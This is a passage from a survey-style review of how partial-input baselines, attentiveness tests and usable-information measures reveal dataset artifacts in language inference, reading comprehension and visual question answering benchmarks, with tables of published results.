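Handwritten edits are slow to produce, so Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, took items that a model had labeled entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with one from a randomly chosen example. The new premise is almost always unrelated to the hypothesis, which makes "neutral" the right answer. The percentage of answers that change, which they call attentiveness, is zero for a model that ignores the premise.

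The test works for other tasks with two-part inputs, and they applied it to ten datasets. If a question is paired with an unrelated passage, for instance, the model should say that there is no answer. They checked 50 swaps per dataset by hand, and 92% to 100% had the expected effect on the label. For SNLI, only 70% did, because many of its captions describe similar people and a random premise can therefore contradict the hypothesis. They left SNLI out, so their study does not retest the source of half of Srikanth and Rudinger's edits. The table gives the range across fine-tuned models for seven of the datasets.

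| Dataset | Task | Replaced part | Attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Inference, two labels | Premise | 97.0–100% |
| WANLI | Inference, three labels | Premise | 97.8–99.8% |
| MultiNLI | Inference, three labels | Premise | 46.9–81.8% |
| QQP | Paraphrase detection | One question | 97.1–99.9% |
| PAWS | Paraphrase detection | One sentence | 78.7–100% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reading comprehension | Passage | 97.6–99.5% |
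| VQA 2.0 | Questions about pictures | Picture | 63.6–65.1% |

Whether a trained model uses the premise depends on the dataset. Models trained on MultiNLI often kept their answer when the premise was replaced with one unrelated to the hypothesis. In five of the six model families, the larger model was more accurate on MultiNLI than the smaller one but kept its answer more often after this replacement.

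A high partial-input score does not predict low attentiveness. Elazar and colleagues point to SQuAD 2.0, where a question-only model reached 98.5% and full-input models were still attentive. This is weak evidence, because their question-only model was given an unrelated passage with the answer inserted. That task may be easier than the original, on which their best full-input model scored 89.6%.

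On QQP, T5-base scored 78.8% when given only one question from each pair, compared with 63.2% for always choosing the most common answer and 91.5% for the full-input model. The retained share of the full-input model's gain over the most common answer was therefore 0.55, higher than the 0.45 for T5-base on MultiNLI. Yet T5-base's attentiveness was also higher on QQP, at 99.9% compared with 81.3% on MultiNLI.

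However, a model can easily achieve high attentiveness for the wrong reasons. Two random questions share few words, so a model that only counted shared words would correctly reject them as paraphrases, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge. A tendency to answer "neutral" also raises attentiveness. As the number of worked examples in the prompt went from zero to nine, GPT-3's accuracy on MultiNLI rose from 53.7% to 77.4%, but its attentiveness fell from 92.9% to 62.0%. Elazar and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation, since a model that had memorized labels would tend to repeat them after the swap. GPT-3 may also have been more likely to answer "neutral" when it had no examples.

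Low attentiveness is more informative, and ordinary accuracy does not reveal it. When Elazar and colleagues retrained T5-large on MultiNLI with added pairs that were randomly mismatched and labeled neutral, its attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy stayed at 89.3%.

Replacing each premise with a random one also exposes attestation bias, because "entailment" is then never the right answer. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) used this method to measure the bias in large language models.

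### How much the premise adds

Usable information, the measure that Ethayarajh and colleagues applied to datasets, reflects how sure a model is of its answer, which accuracy does not. It also excludes information that a model can't extract, such as the content of an encrypted text.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the measure to cover what one input adds to another. They wanted to study the internal representations of language models, but the definition applies equally to a premise and a hypothesis. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a family of models, such as all the versions of BERT that training could produce. The remaining uncertainty about the label $Y$, given an input $R$, is the lowest average log loss that any model in the family can achieve:

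$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\right]$$

Here $f[R](Y)$ is the probability that model $f$ gives to the correct label. The conditional usable information in the premise $P$, given the hypothesis $H$, is the reduction in that uncertainty when the family also gets the premise:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(P \to Y \mid H) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid H) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid H, P)$$

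A researcher can estimate how much the premise helps predict the label beyond the hypothesis alone by training one model on the hypotheses with a constant in place of the premise and another on both sentences, then taking the difference between their average log losses on held-out data. This takes no more compute than a retrained ablation.

Ethayarajh and colleagues report usable information for BERT on SNLI separately for each label. Averaging over the three labels, which are about equally common, gives these figures:

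| Input | Usable information about the label |
|---|---|
| Both sentences | 1.19 bits |
| Both sentences, words shuffled | 1.11 bits |
| Hypothesis only | 0.57 bits |
| Words that the sentences share | 0.30 bits |
| Premise only | 0.00 bits |

The premise therefore adds about 0.62 bits to the hypothesis, and the hypothesis alone retains 48% of the information BERT gets from both sentences. Measured by accuracy, using Feng and colleagues' BERT scores, it retains 66%. The two shares probably differ partly because a hypothesis-only model often predicts the right label without assigning it a high probability.

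A model can use the premise without reasoning from it. Shuffling the words removes only 0.08 bits, so BERT can get most of its information without knowing who did what to whom. In Feng and colleagues' code-word dataset, the premise adds the full 1.58 bits even though the task requires no inference.

The measure also depends on the model family. A classifier that adds up a separate weight for each code word extracts nothing from the nine pairs, because no word favors any label, but a small neural network could extract everything. Hewitt and colleagues take no position on which family is right and say the choice must come from outside the theory.

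Estimates of usable information can be inaccurate if the dataset is small or the model overfits. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models on SNLI for ten rounds, estimated usable information fell to its lowest level while accuracy had barely declined, because the models assigned lower probabilities to correct labels before they began predicting wrong ones. The definition also requires a probability for each possible answer, which is awkward for free-text tasks.

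### When a predictive cue is a flaw

None of these measurements determine whether a cue should be in the dataset at all. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest view. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of a word, gives any information about the label. With $|Y|$ possible labels, this means that for every feature $x_i$:

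$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{|Y|}$$

"Competency Problems" argues that in tests of language understanding, no single word should by itself give information about the correct label. The word "amazing" is more common in positive reviews than in negative ones, but competent readers know that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic, so they don't judge a review by that word alone. A model that does has learned how often people use the word in praise without learning how words combine to form meaning.

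They also model how cues arise. Suppose people draw from unbiased examples with two labels, but when an example pairs a particular word with a negative label, they reject it with probability $r$ and draw another. An example containing that word then has a positive label with probability $1/(2-r)$, which is two thirds when $r$ is 0.5. Collecting more data the same way makes this imbalance easier to detect but doesn't remove it.

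To detect it, they compare the observed share $\hat{p}$ of a word's occurrences that have a given label with the share $p_0$ expected if the word carried no information:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of times a word occurs, and $p_0$ is one third for SNLI. The threshold is strict because 28,000 words are tested at once. A word that occurs 100 times passes if about 57% of its occurrences have the same label, while about 36% is enough for a word that occurs 10,000 times. Even "for" and "to" are cues for the neutral label.

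These weak cues can affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave single words as input to a model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly linked to it with the 50 least linked. The strongly linked words raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the least linked words did. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect could be different in real sentences.

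Their condition does not rule out shortcuts. Feng and colleagues' nine code-word pairs meet it perfectly and still allow one. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, make the same point with four short reviews, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. No single word predicts the label, but a model can memorize the pairs and then misread "not very good" as positive. Balancing the pairs as well would move the problem to longer combinations, and balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn.

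Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that some cues are worth learning. Writers leave most things unsaid, so readers need defaults, such as that people are happy to receive gifts. The question "Who is the US president?" has a sensible answer even when no year is given. They make an exception for social stereotypes, and would prefer models that can abstain or request clarification when the context is insufficient. Models that can't abstain may be far too confident in a default. For example, a sentiment classifier labeled the ambiguous sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I ..." as positive with 99.99% confidence.

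Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, asks instead whether changing a word would change the label. If the reviewers in a dataset love pizza, "pizza" predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" would not make a particular review negative. This is the kind of correlation to remove. Conversely, if "not" appears in half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, it doesn't predict the label on its own, but deleting it can reverse a review's meaning. Telling these cases apart takes knowledge of the task in addition to the correlations.

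By this standard, many of the cues in SNLI are not simply errors. Joshi and colleagues describe negation as necessary but not sufficient, since removing "not" from a contradiction would usually change the label, but adding "not" to another pair would not reliably produce a contradiction. A good model has to combine such a word with the premise. The same is true of "cats" in a hypothesis that contradicts a premise about dogs.

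The disagreement is partly about purpose. Schwartz and Stanovsky are mainly concerned with training data, where a model can benefit from learning a sensible default. Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on the word "amazing" is useful for classifying reviews, but object to it when the goal is to test understanding. If a score is meant to show that a model used the evidence, a sensible default undermines it as much as an artifact does. For example, a model that correctly says experts are sentient has not shown that it read the premise.

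### Items, datasets and models

A hypothesis-only result on a single item is weak evidence about whether that item can be answered without its premise. Suppose a classifier reaches 67% accuracy on three equally common labels by reliably getting some items right from the hypothesis and guessing the rest at random. It then gets about half of the items right reliably, and a quarter of its correct answers are lucky guesses. When the classifier gets an item wrong, a shortcut that uses slightly more information may still get it right, as happened with 15% of the hard SNLI examples.

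A high score from a retrained hypothesis-only model is strong evidence that the dataset's hypotheses contain usable cues. A low score shows only that this kind of model learned no such cues from this much training data. Like these scores, conditional usable information describes the dataset, not the behavior of a particular model.

A claim about a model has to be tested on that model, with a premise supplied. If the model keeps its answer when a new premise calls for a different one, it has ignored or misunderstood the premise. If it changes to the right answer, it has used the premise on that item, though possibly through a shortcut such as word overlap. Most of the models in these experiments date from 2018 to 2022, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

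## Reading comprehension: answers found without the passage or the question

In a reading comprehension test, a system gets a passage and a question about it, and researchers can remove either one. A question-only model is like a hypothesis-only model in language inference. If a passage-only model, which never sees the question, does well, the passages may contain few plausible answers, or the questions may often ask for the same kind of thing.

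### Five benchmarks with half the input missing

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran both ablations on five popular benchmarks, most of whose creators had not reported such scores. They trained neural networks on corrupted copies of the data. They removed the question by giving each passage a random one while keeping the original answer. To remove the passage, they gave each question a random passage. For benchmarks that require the answer to come from the passage, they wrote passages of random words with the candidate answers scattered among them.

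The bAbI benchmark has 20 small tasks, and a program generates their stories and questions from templates and a vocabulary of 150 words. A memory network, which looks up stored pieces of text, scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks when given only the passage. On two of those, it matched the full-input network's scores of 94% and 100%. On another task, the score was 91% with only the question and 93% with the full input. The count of 14 makes bAbI look somewhat worse than it is, because Kaushik and Lipton give no chance levels and some tasks ask yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives about 50%.

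Three other benchmarks ask for a missing word. In the Children's Book Test, the passage is 20 consecutive sentences from a book, and the question is the next sentence with one word removed. In CNN, a name is missing from a summary point of a news article, and codes replace all names so that knowledge about the people can't help. Who-did-What keeps the real names. It removes a name from the first sentence of one news article and supplies another article about the same events. The guessing column below is one divided by the average number of candidate answers.

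| Benchmark | Guessing | Question only | Passage only | Full input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 10% | 50.6% | 40.8% | 74.9% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 10% | 54.0% | 36.7% | 70.7% |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 10% | 55.7% | 36.0% | 52.5% |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 10% | 56.9% | 30.1% | 55.2% |
| Who-did-What (strict setting) | about 29% | 41.8% | 52.2% | 67.0% |
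| CNN | about 4% | 25.6% | 38.3% | 77.8% |

For verbs and prepositions, the network did better without the story. That makes sense, since the rest of a sentence usually determines which preposition fits. (These two rows come from the memory network and the others from a stronger one, the Gated Attention Reader.)

Kaushik and Lipton consider CNN the most carefully designed of these fill-in-the-blank tests and suggest that the coded names may be the reason. CNN compares less favorably when accuracy is corrected for guessing. With the passage alone, a model retains about 47% of the full-input network's above-chance accuracy on CNN and about 61% on Who-did-What. Coding the names hides who the people are but not which name is prominent in the article.

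Kaushik and Lipton also cut each story in the Children's Book Test down to its last sentence. A memory network scored 22.8% on names with that sentence and 22.6% with all 20. With only the last sentence, it scored 3.8 points higher on prepositions, but 3.8 lower on verbs and 6.8 lower on common nouns. They conclude that only the last sentence is needed for comparable accuracy. That holds for this weak network, except on common nouns. The Gated Attention Reader scored 74.9% on names, so the earlier sentences may well contain information that the memory network couldn't use.

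### Why SQuAD looked sound

The fifth benchmark, SQuAD, has over 100,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a stretch of words from the paragraph. Kaushik and Lipton tested a network called QANet and measured F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. QANet scored 79.1 with the full input, 14.8 with only the paragraph and 4.0 with only the question. They call SQuAD "unusually carefully-designed."

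The question-only result is weaker evidence than it looks. The network had to pick the answer out of gibberish that also contained the answers to other questions. It also contained little knowledge of the world, so it could hardly have answered a factual question from memory.

SQuAD's questions did not change between 2018 and 2026, but newer language models can answer some of them without the passage. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) tested small models trained on ordinary text and matching models trained on anonymized text. With ordinary text, a model with 135 million parameters answered 11.2% of the questions without the passage, and one with 3 billion answered 39.7%. With anonymized text, the scores were 0.4% and 1.9%. The gap indicates that the ordinary models answered mainly from factual knowledge, since both kinds of model could have used cues in the wording of the questions.

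### Removing one kind of information at a time

A model that fails without the passage may still need very little of it. In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Stenetorp and colleagues (2019) therefore listed twelve skills that reading might require and paired each with an ablation that removes the information the skill depends on. For example, they replaced numbers with random ones to test whether questions require basic arithmetic.

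Let $f$ be a model, $x$ a question with its passage, $y$ the right answer and $\sigma_i$ the ablation for skill $i$. The question is solvable without that skill if

$$f(x) = y \quad \text{and} \quad f(\sigma_i(x)) = y$$

A model's failure on the damaged input doesn't show that the question requires the missing information, since another model might still succeed. The researchers used BERT-large on ten datasets, and for most ablations they trained it on intact text and damaged only the test items.

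To test one of the twelve skills, working out what a sentence means from how its words combine, the researchers shuffled the words within each sentence. On datasets where the answer is a stretch of the passage, they shuffled pieces as long as the answer, so that the answer stayed whole. F1 on SQuAD fell from 91.5 to 62.1. A model trained on shuffled sentences scored 82.4, so much of the drop came from unfamiliarity with scrambled text. Averaged over the ten datasets, the model kept 78.5% of its original score without retraining and 91.8% with it.

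These percentages include answers the model would get right by guessing. On MultiRC, where guessing gives 50%, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 71.4% without retraining. The ratio of the two accuracies is 0.92, but after subtracting 50 points from each, the retained share is 0.76.

The second skill is following how sentences relate to each other, which the ablation tests by shuffling the sentences. F1 on SQuAD fell by only 1.2 points, and the average over all datasets was 95.4% of the original score. The largest drop, from 63.6 to 53.7, was on HotpotQA, whose questions are supposed to combine facts from different paragraphs.

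Another ablation replaces every word with its part of speech and a number, so that "Virgin Mary" might become "noun7 noun8." The model trained on this code, which has 248 distinct symbols, still scored 61.2 on SQuAD. One question asks to whom the Virgin Mary allegedly appeared in 1858 in Lourdes. The passage says that she "reputedly appeared to Saint Bernadette Soubirous in 1858," so a model can match the symbols and pick those that follow "appeared to." Answering this way requires the passage but not the meanings of its words.

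People could often answer from the altered text too. Sugawara and colleagues took 20 SQuAD questions that the model had answered correctly and shuffled the words within each sentence. People could still find grounds for the answer in 70% of them, about the same as the model's score. On 20 questions from RACE, a multiple-choice exam, they shuffled the words of the whole passage. People could solve 30% and the model 75%, which suggests that the model was using cues in the answer options.

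### Questions meant to need two paragraphs

Multi-hop questions are supposed to require facts from several places. The HotpotQA dataset supplies ten paragraphs with each question, two that were used to write it and eight distractors. *HotpotQA* (2018) estimated that about 6% of the questions in a sample could be answered from just one of those two paragraphs.

A year later, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a version of BERT that processes each paragraph separately and takes the answer from the most promising one. It can't combine paragraphs, but it scored 67.1 F1, compared with 69.8 for the best published system at the time. They also gave people 200 questions of a type that links two paragraphs through a shared entity. People who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.4 F1. A different group, given only the paragraph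 with the answer and the eight distractors, scored 82.1.

One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain Congolese reserve protects. The reader is supposed to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that people used to call bonobos pygmy chimpanzees. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so the reader can answer without finding out which animal the reserve protects.

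Min and colleagues sorted 100 linking questions by hand. Of these, 27 needed both paragraphs, and 35 needed only one because the distractors were too weak, as in the bonobo case. In another 26, part of the question was enough to identify the answer, and 8 had never involved two steps. The remaining 4 had faulty answers and were left out. Weak distractors explain only about half of the shortcuts. The 34 other shortcut questions would need just one paragraph whatever the distractors were. That share is far above the makers' estimate of 6%, although their estimate also covered questions that compare two things.

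Replacing the distractors helped less than it first appeared to. When Min and colleagues chose distractor paragraphs that fooled their model, its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but retraining the model with such distractors raised it back to 60.1.

In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) reached a similar conclusion with a model that scores every sentence separately. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. Finding the sentence is easier than giving the answer, so this figure probably overstates how many questions such a model could answer.

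### Building the ablation into the dataset

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) used ablation while making the questions for *MuSiQue*. They chained simple questions from existing datasets so that the answer to one appears in the next. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

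They kept a pair only if it passed two tests. For a trained model $M$, paragraphs $C$, and questions $q_1$ and $q_2$ with answers $a_1$ and $a_2$:

$$M(q_1; \varnothing) \neq a_1 \quad \text{and} \quad M(q_2^{\text{masked}}; C) \neq a_2$$

The model must fail on the first question when it has no paragraphs, and on the second when it has the paragraphs but the linking name is blank, as in "Who succeeded ___?" In practice, the researchers set thresholds on the F1 scores of two models. About three quarters of the first questions met their requirement, but only 26.5% of the second questions did.

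They then compared the result with HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, a dataset that combines facts using handwritten rules. They trained all models on about 20,000 questions and report F1 scores.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| One paragraph at a time | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Passages only | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Question only | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |

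*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020), which introduced 2WikiMultihopQA, reports an earlier test with a single-paragraph model. The model scored 8.7 points lower on 2WikiMultihopQA than on HotpotQA, and the paper cites this as a sign that many questions need several steps. That test missed the result shown in the table, where a model that never sees the question scores 50.1.

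MuSiQue's filters nearly eliminated models' ability to answer from only the question or only the passages. They had less effect on answering from a single paragraph than the fall to 32.0 suggests, because MuSiQue is also harder for models given the full input. The best full-input model scored 49.8 on MuSiQue, compared with 79.8 on 2WikiMultihopQA, so models given one paragraph reach 64% of the best score on MuSiQue and 75% on 2WikiMultihopQA.

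Keeping the training and test questions apart mattered as much as the filters. The simple questions recur in many combinations, so Trivedi and colleagues kept every simple question, answer and supporting paragraph in the training set out of the test set. When they split the data at random instead, the passage-only score rose from 3.4 to 69.5.

A stricter version pairs each question with two sets of paragraphs, one of which lacks the answer to one of the steps. A model gets no credit unless it recognizes which set is sufficient. The single-paragraph model scored 2.3 on these pairs, and the best full-input model scored 34.8.

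### Models that already know the answer

Both of MuSiQue's tests depend on the model $M$, and the paper used models from around 2020. *Hi-Q* (2026) reports that, given only the question, GPT-4o-mini scores 21.7 F1 on MuSiQue and GPT-5 scores 37.6. Neither was trained specifically for the dataset, unlike the earlier question-only model that scored 4.6. A large language model can answer a question such as the one about Namibia's first president from general knowledge, even when the question is split into two steps.

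Some questions about long documents can also be answered without the documents. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, tested twelve language models with and without the documents, and average accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.31 without them. The models could still give some well-known public facts, such as the 2030 target date for malaria goals. But without the document, one model said that people faced "many" obstacles where the text listed two. *MGAL* concludes that performance comes largely from the documents. This is fair on average, but the models still got more than two fifths of their raw score without them.

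As with Srikanth and Rudinger's edited premises, models that score well without the evidence can still rely heavily on it when it is supplied. In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) selected questions that six open-weight models answered correctly without any passage, then supplied a passage with a false answer. The models switched to that answer in 75.4% of cases. When the passage was true but concerned another year, place or entity, they switched in 29.3%. These models have at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may be harder to mislead.

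### Deleting one example from a puzzle

Removing a whole passage shows how much a model can do without it, but not which parts the model needs. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) studied this with 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives phrases in an unfamiliar language with English translations and asks for new translations. In principle, the examples contain everything a solver needs.

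Their Question Damage Score estimates how many questions become unanswerable when one example is missing. Let $W_r$ be the words in question $r$ and its official answer that also occur in the examples. For example $j$:

$$D_Q(j) = \left|\{\, r : \text{some word in } W_r \text{ occurs in example } j \text{ and in no other} \,\}\right|$$

In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one example contains *hoti*, meaning "is." Two questions involve this word, so the example's score is 2. A puzzle counts as fragile if at least one example scores above zero, and 46 of the 53 puzzles are.

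Majmudar and Filatova tested three models on the intact puzzles and on copies missing a random example, the highest-scoring example, or all examples. They told the models to write "N/A" when a question couldn't be answered. The table gives the average share of answers that exactly matched the official answers.

| Model | Intact | Random example deleted | Highest-scoring example deleted | No examples |
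|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.425 | 0.407 | 0.406 | 0.173 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.313 | 0.241 | 0.293 | 0.151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.730 | 0.697 | 0.662 | 0.270 |

With no examples, the models retained between 37% and 48% of their scores. Guessing explains almost none of this, because a word-for-word translation is almost impossible to guess. The models may already have known some of the languages, which include Turkish, Swedish and Welsh, and they may also have seen the published solutions. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

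Deleting one example made little difference on average, partly because each deletion affects only a few of a puzzle's questions. Only Gemini's drop after targeted deletion was statistically significant. The models seldom abstained. Gemini left two puzzles unanswered because of a targeted deletion, and GPT-5.4 left none.

Majmudar and Filatova put more weight on 21 puzzles that Gemini, acting as a judge, had called unsolvable after a deletion. Gemini still scored at least as high on the shortened puzzles as on the originals, and in seven cases it scored higher, for instance 0.90 instead of 0.70 on a Cherokee puzzle. Majmudar and Filatova argue that deduction from the remaining examples can't easily explain these results.

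That argument is weaker than the count suggests. In 14 of the 21 puzzles the score stayed the same, which would also happen if Gemini had been unable to answer the damaged questions in the first place. On one of these puzzles it scored zero both times. The rises could be partly due to chance, because each model attempted each version only once.

The Pali puzzle also shows that the score can overstate the damage. Gemini scored 0.88, or seven of the eight questions, both before and after the deletion, so it must have answered at least one of the two damaged questions correctly. The word *hoti* is still in the prompt because one of those questions asks for a translation of a sentence containing it. A solver who knows the other words in that sentence ("king," "village's" and "god") can guess that *hoti* means "is" and then use it in the other question. Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge that their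 word-matching rule is an approximation and that models may infer missing forms.

### Invented, unseen and altered passages

Sugawara and colleagues suggested using fictional texts to keep models from answering with prior knowledge, and several recent benchmarks do this. *The SMeL Test* (2025) generates documents about plausible but nonexistent things, so any claim a model repeats about them must come from the documents. The method in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) uses templates to turn a database of made-up facts into documents and questions, and it can produce a fresh set whenever an old one may have leaked.

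Models may still be able to answer questions about fictional facts without the passage if the benchmark is built from templates, because templates can leave learnable patterns, as they did in VSI-Bench. To check for these patterns, the makers of a fictional benchmark would also need to train a question-only model.

Another option is to use text that models have not yet seen. *RepLiQA* (2024) does this and instructs question writers to include details that tie each question to its document and to take the answer from the document rather than outside knowledge. The protection is temporary, because new models may train on the documents once they are public. The same applies to recent news.

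Test makers can also keep a real passage and change the facts in it. *LastingBench* (2025) identifies questions that models seem to answer from memory, then rewrites the key evidence in the passage to contradict what the model has memorized. After this context edit, a model that relies on memory will give the old answer. But a model may also give the old answer because it understood the passage and rejected it as false. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, models didn't adopt the false answer about a quarter of the time, which is the better response for a user who wants the truth. Invented passages avoid this conflict because the model has no memorized facts that contradict them.

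To interpret a low score without the evidence, test makers also need the score with it, because broken or impossible questions also produce low scores. *ContinuousBench* (2026), which tests what models learn from a body of text, reports both scores for its two sets of questions. On one set, models with 1 and 4 billion parameters scored about 1% before training on the text, and 88.2% and 96.4% after. On the other set, which is about news, they scored 9.6% and 14.1% before training, and 51.3% and 70.4% after.

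## Visual question answering: the first blind baselines and the repaired datasets

In visual question answering, a system gets a picture and a question about it, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?" Blind models, which get only the question, did so well on the first large dataset for this task that researchers rebuilt it twice. Researchers also began using blind models to train better models for the full task, but much of the apparent improvement had little to do with how those models used the pictures.

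### The VQA dataset

For *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) collected about 614,000 questions on 204,721 photographs. They asked crowd workers to stump an imaginary "smart robot" using only questions that require the picture to answer. Ten other workers answered each question, mostly with a single word. A system gets full credit for any answer that at least three of them gave.

The table compares simple strategies, neural networks and people, in percent.

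| | All questions | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 29.7 | 70.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Commonest answer for the question's first words | 37.5 | 71.0 | 35.8 | 9.4 |
| Network, question only | 50.4 | 78.4 | 34.7 | 30.0 |
| Network, question and picture | 57.8 | 80.5 | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| People, question only | 40.8 | 67.6 | 25.8 | 21.2 |
| People, question and picture | 83.3 | 95.8 | 83.4 | 72.7 |

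The blind network's retained share is 0.74 if chance is defined as the score for always answering "yes." The picture added only about 2 points on yes/no and number questions. The share is high partly because the full-input network was weak, and it would fall to 0.39 if people who saw the picture were the comparison instead.

The blind network also beat people who had to guess without the picture, by almost 10 points. People know far more about the world than a network from 2015, so its advantage probably came from having studied the dataset's other answers. (The people and the networks answered different portions of the test questions, but this hardly matters, since the best network's scores on the two portions differ by only 0.4 points.)

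### Why blind guessing worked

One cause is that the answers are heavily skewed. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2017) report in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "2" is the right answer to 39% of questions starting with "How many," and "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of those starting with "What sport is."

The other cause is that people wrote the questions while looking at the picture. Hardly anyone asks "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" unless there is one. As a result, a model that answers "yes" to every question starting with "Do you see a" scores 87% on those questions. Goyal and colleagues credit this observation to Zhang and colleagues, who called it visual priming bias. Telling people to write questions that require the picture could not prevent this bias, because it appears only across many questions.

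To prevent a blind model from doing well, the answers have to vary for each question, and making every answer equally common across the whole dataset would not have ensured that. Questions that start with "Is there a clock" have the answer "yes" 98% of the time, and those that start with "Is the man standing" have the answer "no" 69% of the time. A blind model could use both patterns to guess well even if the dataset had equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers.

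### A second picture for each question

Goyal and colleagues therefore looked for a second picture for every question. They showed a worker the question, its current answer and the 24 photographs that an image-recognition network rated most similar to the original. The worker had to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. For "Who is wearing glasses?", for example, the man wears them in one picture and the woman in the other. Ten more workers then answered the question for the new picture. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million question-picture pairs.

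This context edit replaces the photograph instead of altering it, and it did not always work. For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable picture among the 24. Sometimes the object the question asked about was too small for similar photographs to include it, and sometimes the alternative was rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. In about 9% of cases, the majority answer for the new picture matched the original answer. Roughly 70% of the original questions therefore ended up with two pictures and two different answers.

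The answers became more varied. Their entropy, a measure of how hard they are to predict, rose by 56% on average across question types, and "baseball" became slightly more common than "tennis" as an answer to the sports questions. The table shows how the scores changed. The last column uses only about half of the new training data, to match the size of the old training set.

| Model | Trained and tested on v1 | Trained on v1, tested on v2 | Trained and tested on v2 |
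|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.4 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| Question only | 48.2 | 41.4 | 41.5 |
| The 2015 network | 54.4 | 47.6 | 49.2 |
| HieCoAtt | 57.1 | 50.3 | 51.9 |
| MCB, winner of a 2016 competition | 60.4 | 54.2 | 56.1 |

Models trained on v1 with access to the images lost between 6.1 and 6.8 points when tested on v2, about as much as the blind model. Goyal and colleagues conclude that these models had been relying on the skewed answers. The similar losses fit that explanation, but v2 is also visually harder because its paired images look alike.

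The repair modestly reduced the blind model's retained share, measured against MCB, from 0.63 on v1 to 0.54 on v2. The share is still 0.54 when both models train on all of the v2 data.

Scoring whole pairs is stricter, because a blind model can't get both pictures right. HieCoAtt got both right for 13.5% of pairs when trained on v1 and 17.7% when trained on the balanced v2 data. It gave the same answer to both pictures in 59.9% of pairs with v1 training and still did so in 49.4% with v2 training.

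### Different answers in training and testing

In VQA v2, answers are distributed similarly in the training and test sets, so a model can still exploit any remaining imbalance. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) removed that advantage by redividing the existing questions between training and test sets, and called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors."

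They grouped the questions by their first few words and their answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group if both answers are "white," but if the dog is black, the question about it belongs to another group. Each group went entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set. They chose training groups that covered as many of the words in the test groups as possible, so that models would not face unfamiliar concepts. In the version made from VQA v2, training questions contain 99% of the distinct words in the test questions, excluding words like "is" and "the."

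Models that had learned which answer usually follows "What color is the" were now at a disadvantage:

| Model | VQA v2, all | VQA-CP v2, all | VQA v2, yes/no | VQA-CP v2, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer for the question type | 32.1 | 8.8 | 64.4 | 19.4 |
| Question only | 43.0 | 16.0 | 68.0 | 35.1 |
| SAN | 52.0 | 25.0 | 68.9 | 38.4 |
| MCB | 59.7 | 36.3 | 77.9 | 41.0 |

On yes/no questions, every model in the table scored below the 50% expected from random guessing, so what the models had learned in training biased them toward the wrong answer.

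The pictures helped SAN and MCB at least as much on VQA-CP as on VQA v2. SAN, a network that learns which parts of a picture to attend to, led the blind model by 9.0 points on both datasets, while MCB's lead grew from 16.7 points on VQA v2 to 20.4 on VQA-CP. On VQA-CP, the models lost the help they had been getting from the questions.

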